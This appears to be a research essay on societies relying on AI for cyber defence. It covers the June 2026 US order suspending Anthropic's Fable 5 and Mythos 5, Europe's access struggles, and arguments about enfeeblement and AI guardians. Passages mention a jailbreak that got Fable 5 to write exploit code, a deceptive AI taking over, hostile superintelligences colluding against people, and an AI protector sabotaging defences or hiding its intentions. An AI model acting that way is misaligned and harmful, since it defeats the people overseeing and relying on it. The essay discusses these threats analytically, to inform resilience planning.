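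Attacks outside the laboratory have been slower to change. In early November British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations can fix weaknesses of this kind without Mythos.

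### Who had access before June

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

By 12 May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the company's most advanced cyber AI model, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had also demanded access, The Next Web reports. Top American banks already had the model, so they could look for weaknesses that their European competitors could not.

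Observers disagreed about the reason. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Ilves puts more of the blame on Europe. Placing such a model on the European market would bring it under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a closed preview might avoid that. Ilves also points out that the EU had no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted, as Britain had in AISI. These explanations can all be true, but the lack of a trusted testing body is the only one of these problems that Europe could fix without changing its laws or persuading Washington.

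Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed at the start of June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA still had to negotiate the terms, and the Brussels research centre CEPS prematurely listed it in mid-June among the organisations that already had Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care or communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays press reports, lists France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

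### The cut-off of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
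| 18 June | Members of the House of Representatives from both parties ask for the order's legal basis |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all of them. The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying with an order that applied only to foreigners, although CEPS wrote that the government had ordered both models offline worldwide. Bloomberg's *Anthropic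 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

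Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and one of its own small, cheap models, and all eight succeeded. If that is right, the order did very little to deny attackers this capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result, but it names the models, so others can repeat the test. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order.

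The government partly relented after two weeks. A Commerce Department letter of 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to receive Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the tool was slightly less useful to some defenders when they regained access.

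Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how it releases future models. Cybersecurity News reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Foreign users could reasonably conclude from this that their access now depended on American approval.

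For many foreign partners, the interruption lasted longer than the 18 days between the order and its lifting. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. An update the next day said that access to both models was restored, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing it about three months after Anthropic offered access.

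### What users fell back on

Anthropic's other models stayed available. Taken literally, that included Mythos Preview, if partners were still using it, though the company did not name it. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, ran on the less capable Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's models were unaffected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in guidance republished by Mondaq, advised companies to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and either disable it or connect it to something else. Security teams could also go back to searching by hand, which is far slower.

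It is unclear how many users took each course. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but in its two statements it did not estimate how many repairs the disruption delayed or say whether any attack succeeded because of it.

The damage was probably small. Users had had the new models for only three days, too little time to build much around them or lose the habit of working without them. Maintainers also still had many known flaws to repair. At the pace of Glasswing's first six weeks, the 1,499 unpatched vulnerabilities that Anthropic had already reported to open-source projects would have taken nearly two years to patch, although many fixes were probably on the way. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC noticed did not begin until September.

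A cut-off after several years of daily use would be a harder test, because by then a team might have lost the analysts who could do the work without the tools. The evidence on how fast such skills fade is still weak, however. Defenders had no warning in June, so they could use only what they already had.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon cut off Anthropic, its supplier, in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The American military was already using Claude on classified networks when it demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

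On 27 February 2026, when the Pentagon's deadline ran out, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as its Pentagon contract. The war with Iran began the next day, and press reports said that American forces were still using Claude in it.

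Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the label, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding the company. By May, Schaefer reports, Anthropic had been left out of a deal to supply AI tools for classified networks.

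The six-month deadline was political, and nobody had measured how long the change would take. But it roughly indicates what the government thought reasonable for a customer with a huge budget and several American suppliers. A replacement has to pass security checks before it can run on a secret network, and staff have to test every tool they built around the old model. A European ministry that lost all American models at once would have the same work to do with far fewer suppliers.

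### European responses up to December

European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe could not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. A sovereign model, one that a country or the EU develops and runs itself, would be safe from an American export order. The nearest candidates come from the French company Mistral, which Schaefer describes as far behind American firms in both its models and its funding for data centres. For now, a sovereign model could take over routine work like sorting alerts, but could not match Mythos at finding difficult flaws.

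Open-weight models are a quicker substitute. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can keep and run a copy that no government can switch off. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open-weight models also cost much less to run than closed ones.

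AI models can improve substantially in a few months. In April the best model could defeat a small, weak network, and by November the best could defeat a hardened one. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Attackers can download open models too, and the NCSC partly blames cheap, capable ones for the rise in attacks. An organisation that loses its closed models could therefore have only the same tools as a competent criminal, though that is still much better than having none.

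CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) treats the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that it helps only those with early access. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test dangerous models itself. It also wants rules for the websites that distribute open models, since a ban can't remove copies people have already made.

Using several suppliers protects against a dispute with one of them. In May, while Anthropic was still withholding access, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to the Commission's AI Office and to European businesses and governments, which gave the Commission an alternative within weeks. But both companies are American, so the US government could restrict both at once. A second supplier guards against that only if it is outside American control.

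Access agreements come closest to replacing what Europe lacked, because they provide the strongest models. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into it. The EU is preparing a common plan for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. However, ENISA received Mythos 5 without the newer version 5.1, and a source told Techzine that AISI had not received 5.1 either, despite Britain's long record of testing Anthropic's models.

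The Commission has also suggested that it could obtain access through the AI Office's enforcement powers, which were due to start in August, according to IAPP. These powers may get a reluctant company to provide access, but neither they nor a contract can help much when American law forbids the company to do so.

Britain is planning its own AI defence system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. Chismon, whose agency is building it, warns that autonomous defence isn't ready to rely on and that nobody has yet worked out how to make it safe. Until someone does, Chismon wants organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way", which includes installing patches promptly and closing old accounts. This work doesn't need an AI model, so it can continue even if a foreign government suspends access to one.

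## Arguments about relying on AI for protection

The AI models that Washington cut off in June 2026 helped defenders find and repair flaws in software. Some writers have proposed letting AI protect people from far more than software flaws, for decades or even centuries. Their critics worry that this protection could also fail suddenly, and that by then people would be able to do little for themselves.

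### Proposals for an AI guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and would help to end disease and scarcity. Its builders would strongly inhibit it from changing its own goals or doing anything most people would firmly oppose. Goertzel wanted to buy time before the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict the result. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

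Under Goertzel's plan for an AI nanny, people would keep researching how to make the Singularity turn out well, but they would hand over most of their defence to the nanny. Within 200 years the nanny would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI, so the plan never requires people to defend themselves again. Goertzel calls the 200 years somewhat arbitrary. It is about as long as the Tokugawa peace, after which Japan still had gunsmiths but nobody who had commanded an army in battle. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took charge, when nobody could undo the mistake.

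Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. If so, building the nanny first would save little time. Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals stable while redesigning itself.

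*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. A "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as needed to prevent another superintelligence, so people would presumably still defend themselves against everything else. A "benevolent dictator" runs society under strict rules that most people accept. A "protector god" preserves people's feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists, and those who don't believe in it could hardly plan for its loss.

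In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls for faster work on technologies that favour defence over attack and do not concentrate power. He wants many parties to provide protection. He warns that where attack is easier than defence, someone may pose as a protector and stay in power permanently.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, buildings already filter it out, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. No single supplier could shut down all of these defences. But few of these people could build a tester or a filter, so spreading the equipment widely would not by itself preserve the knowledge needed to make it.

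### Losing influence and losing ability

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could take power away from people without attacking anyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to propose laws, write them and explain existing ones. AI-run security forces could prevent unrest as well as crime.

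Costa Rica is a counterexample to the military part of the argument, since its governments have needed hardly any soldiers since 1948 and still answer to voters. But those governments do need voters' work and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which AI replaces people in all these roles.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people's loss of influence as an existential danger only if it is extensive and permanent. People could have good reason each time they delegate a decision to machines and still weaken the institutions they use to challenge those decisions. The loss becomes permanent if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. On this view, a society's ability to rebuild strongly affects how dangerous its dependence is.

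The "enfeeblement" argument is that people could lose abilities, rather than influence, by relying on AI, even if the AI behaves well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", unable to maintain their own civilisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that weakened institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. It recommends tracking abilities such as numeracy and working memory so that a widespread decline would be noticed.

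Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that Russell's account leaves out the worst loss. People might stop caring enough to put a concern into words, commit under uncertainty and hold one another to promises. In defence, these abilities correspond roughly to political will and command. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it resembles Ibn Khaldun's view that long dependence changes people's character.

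### Testing the enfeeblement argument

Applied to defence, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will do most of the work through which people now practise a defensive task.
2. Without that practice, people will lose the skill.
3. Organisations will not pay for enough other practice to prevent the loss.
4. At some point the AI will fail, become unavailable or need correcting.
5. People will need the skill sooner than they can relearn it.

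AI is already doing some of the work that gives people practice, such as searching code for flaws. It reduces practice less for tasks that people learn mainly through drills, such as evacuating a town, because real cases are rare with or without AI. There is good evidence that people lose skills when they stop doing a task altogether, but weak evidence that experienced people lose them when they keep doing it with AI's help.

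The third premise has some support from economics. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that relies on an automated checker to catch errors and decides how much to invest in its staff's ability to catch them. A better checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation maintains less of it. The table shows their numerical example.

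| Errors caught | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the better checker still lowers their expected costs. An organisation can therefore be left with little human skill to fall back on even if its managers were not careless. The percentages come from a model, not observation, and the result depends on human skill adding something even while the checker works.

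*The Institutional Window* (2026) finds that keeping skill alive becomes harder as AI improves. In its basic model, people learn only from cases that the AI would get wrong. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share h of all cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. But if people learned as much from the cases the AI gets right, π would drop out of the formula and half the cases would be enough. The true figure probably lies in between.

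Regulators can require practice that organisations would otherwise cut. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or else complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Encouraging practice is less reliable than requiring it. The Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

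A little practice without AI may not be enough to keep people resilient. In a simulation reported in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), making people work without AI one day in five left them with a capability score of 0.305 instead of 0.159. That is 92 per cent higher, but still well below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5.

The June 2026 order shows that access to AI can end without notice. People might also have to switch AI off themselves. If liability laws proved too weak to control it, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. AI defences that ran on the same computers would also stop, so the cut would be unsafe for a society that could not manage without them.

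Whether people can relearn a skill in time depends on the threat. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that removing an AI system does not restore the staff and tacit knowledge it displaced. But in Gan and Gan's example, staff start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. The danger is greatest just after the failure, when a clever attacker would strike. The enfeeblement argument is therefore most convincing for tasks that AI performs every day, rarely gets wrong and must perform quickly.

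### Could AI teach people what they have lost?

AI could shorten recovery by storing know-how and teaching it to thousands of people at once. In the earlier illustrative model of skill loss, a shortage of teachers added three and a half years to the recovery of a society with little skill left. AI tutors as good as human instructors could in theory remove that delay.

An AI tutor could help people relearn defensive skills only if it survived whatever disabled the protector. A ministry that uses one company's model for both protection and teaching would lose both at once. Keeping an open-weight model on its own computers would solve that problem, but the model could still teach only what it had learned. The makers of Fogbank, for example, did not know that an impurity mattered, so they could not have told the model about it. Learners would also have to do the work themselves, as Shen and Tamkin's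 experiment with programmers suggests.

Even an excellent tutor takes time, so a society needs some skill to begin with. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Three rounds of losses leave 72.9 per cent of the original skill. To have 1 unit left, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372 units.

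### Attacks too fast for people

Human practice may also be a waste of money if AI can attack faster than people can react, as OpenAI's latest models may soon be able to do. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks flaws are currently easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, but he expects defenders using AI to eventually gain the advantage over attackers using it. If he is right, a country that trained people to search code by hand might be perfecting an outdated skill, as the samurai did with matchlock shooting.

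Some protective tasks can only be done by machines. Nobody can intercept a ballistic missile by hand, so the backup for a missile defence system has to be another machine. But people can often keep a society going without doing the AI's job, as Costa Rica's hospital staff did by using paper forms in 2022. If they have practised, people can also disconnect a network, restore old copies of data and decide which services to save first.

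A less skilled team can also compensate by being more cautious. In Gan and Gan's example, staff at the organisation with the best checker catch 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5, they catch 50.6 per cent with no extra training. But they also block many harmless changes, which an organisation might tolerate for a week but probably not for a year.

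### Several AI systems as a reserve

A second AI may be a better reserve than a human team because it doesn't lose skill while unused. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) advises firms to connect to AI models through an interface that lets them switch suppliers. Buterin applies a similar idea to the whole world in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which responds to a scenario in which a deceptive AI takes over. He asks what would happen if both sides had AI powers instead of just one.

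Using several AI systems together helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only one attack in a thousand. If half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5 per cent of attacks, which is fifty times as many. A fourth system with the same blind spot would hardly help, but a human team that caught only half of the attacks in it would cut the share of attacks missed to about 2.5 per cent.

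The human team can therefore be much worse than the machines and still be the better addition, as long as it makes different mistakes. If it works alongside the AI, it may make the same ones. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of breast scans rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

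There is reason to expect AI systems from different companies to share faults. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an online discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden adds that several hostile superintelligences might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another participant suggests that one of them might side with humanity for a larger share, but Thane Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce such a deal.

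A hostile AI that also built the defences would be worse than an absent one, because it could deliberately build them badly. Tom Davidson suggests asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence while human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts listed, its developers would have reason to be suspicious. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the original scenario, doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. The test requires human experts, so human skill may remain useful for checking an AI protector after people can no longer do its job.

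### Checking that a human reserve works

Many organisations name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. *The AI Resilience Gap* counts this as protection only if the people are in post, can still do the work without AI and practise often enough. It calls the fallback "fictional" if the organisation has closed down the manual process or let it decay, regardless of the official plan.

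Switching the AI off for a day would reveal some missing skills but not every weakness. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a stress test in which the AI stays on but its advice becomes unreliable. Researchers measure how much of people's performance remains and how much they recover. In chess, players' performance with AI help collapsed once the advice became unreliable, but their unaided ability was not similarly disrupted. They apparently still had the skill but did not use it in time.

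Useful drills would therefore test both problems. In one, the AI would become unavailable, and in another it would start giving bad advice without warning, so that staff had to notice and take over. The second is also the closest safe rehearsal for a protector that turns hostile.

### How AI differs from a protecting state

The table below is inferred from the historical cases, the events of 2025 and 2026, and the guardian proposals. It separates AI that a company supplies as a service from a guardian AI that acts on its own.

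| | Protecting state | AI service | Guardian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice of failure** | Days (Ukraine, 2025) to years | None in June 2026; six months for the Pentagon | Perhaps none, if it hides its intentions |
| **Motive** | National interest and domestic politics | Profit, within its home country's laws | Goals that outsiders may be unable to confirm |
| **Substitutes** | Other allies or new forces, often after years | Other models, often within days but weaker | None, if it prevents rivals |
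| **Speed of the threat** | Usually weeks or more to gather an army | Hours or days | As fast as the AI can act |
| **Who can inspect it** | Parliaments, journalists, foreign intelligence | The company and those it admits | Perhaps only other AI systems |

The main advantage of relying on AI rather than the American army is that a government can keep a substitute ready by storing a copy of an open-weight model. The main drawback is short notice, because a company can close an account in minutes, while an army takes months to leave. Short notice is especially dangerous in cyber defence, where a client may have only hours before it needs the protection it has lost.

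In June, Anthropic had to obey its own government at its customers' expense, even though a company's wish to keep its customers may make its motives seem steadier than an ally's. Goertzel argues that a guardian AI need not become greedy, since the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology. That is fair, but a guardian could also be dangerous because its builders gave it the wrong goals by mistake. Goertzel concedes that a safe guardian would be harder to build if its designers poorly understood how it worked inside. Today's leading models are poorly understood in this way.

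An AI could be easier to inspect than an ally, because a client can run a model through thousands of simulated crises. However, the system might behave differently in a real crisis, and the client can't test it without access. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Schneier and Lie argued that a company should not be the only judge of a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws, and should not restrict a society's choices about its own security. Two months later the US government overruled Anthropic, but this gave foreign users no more say than before.
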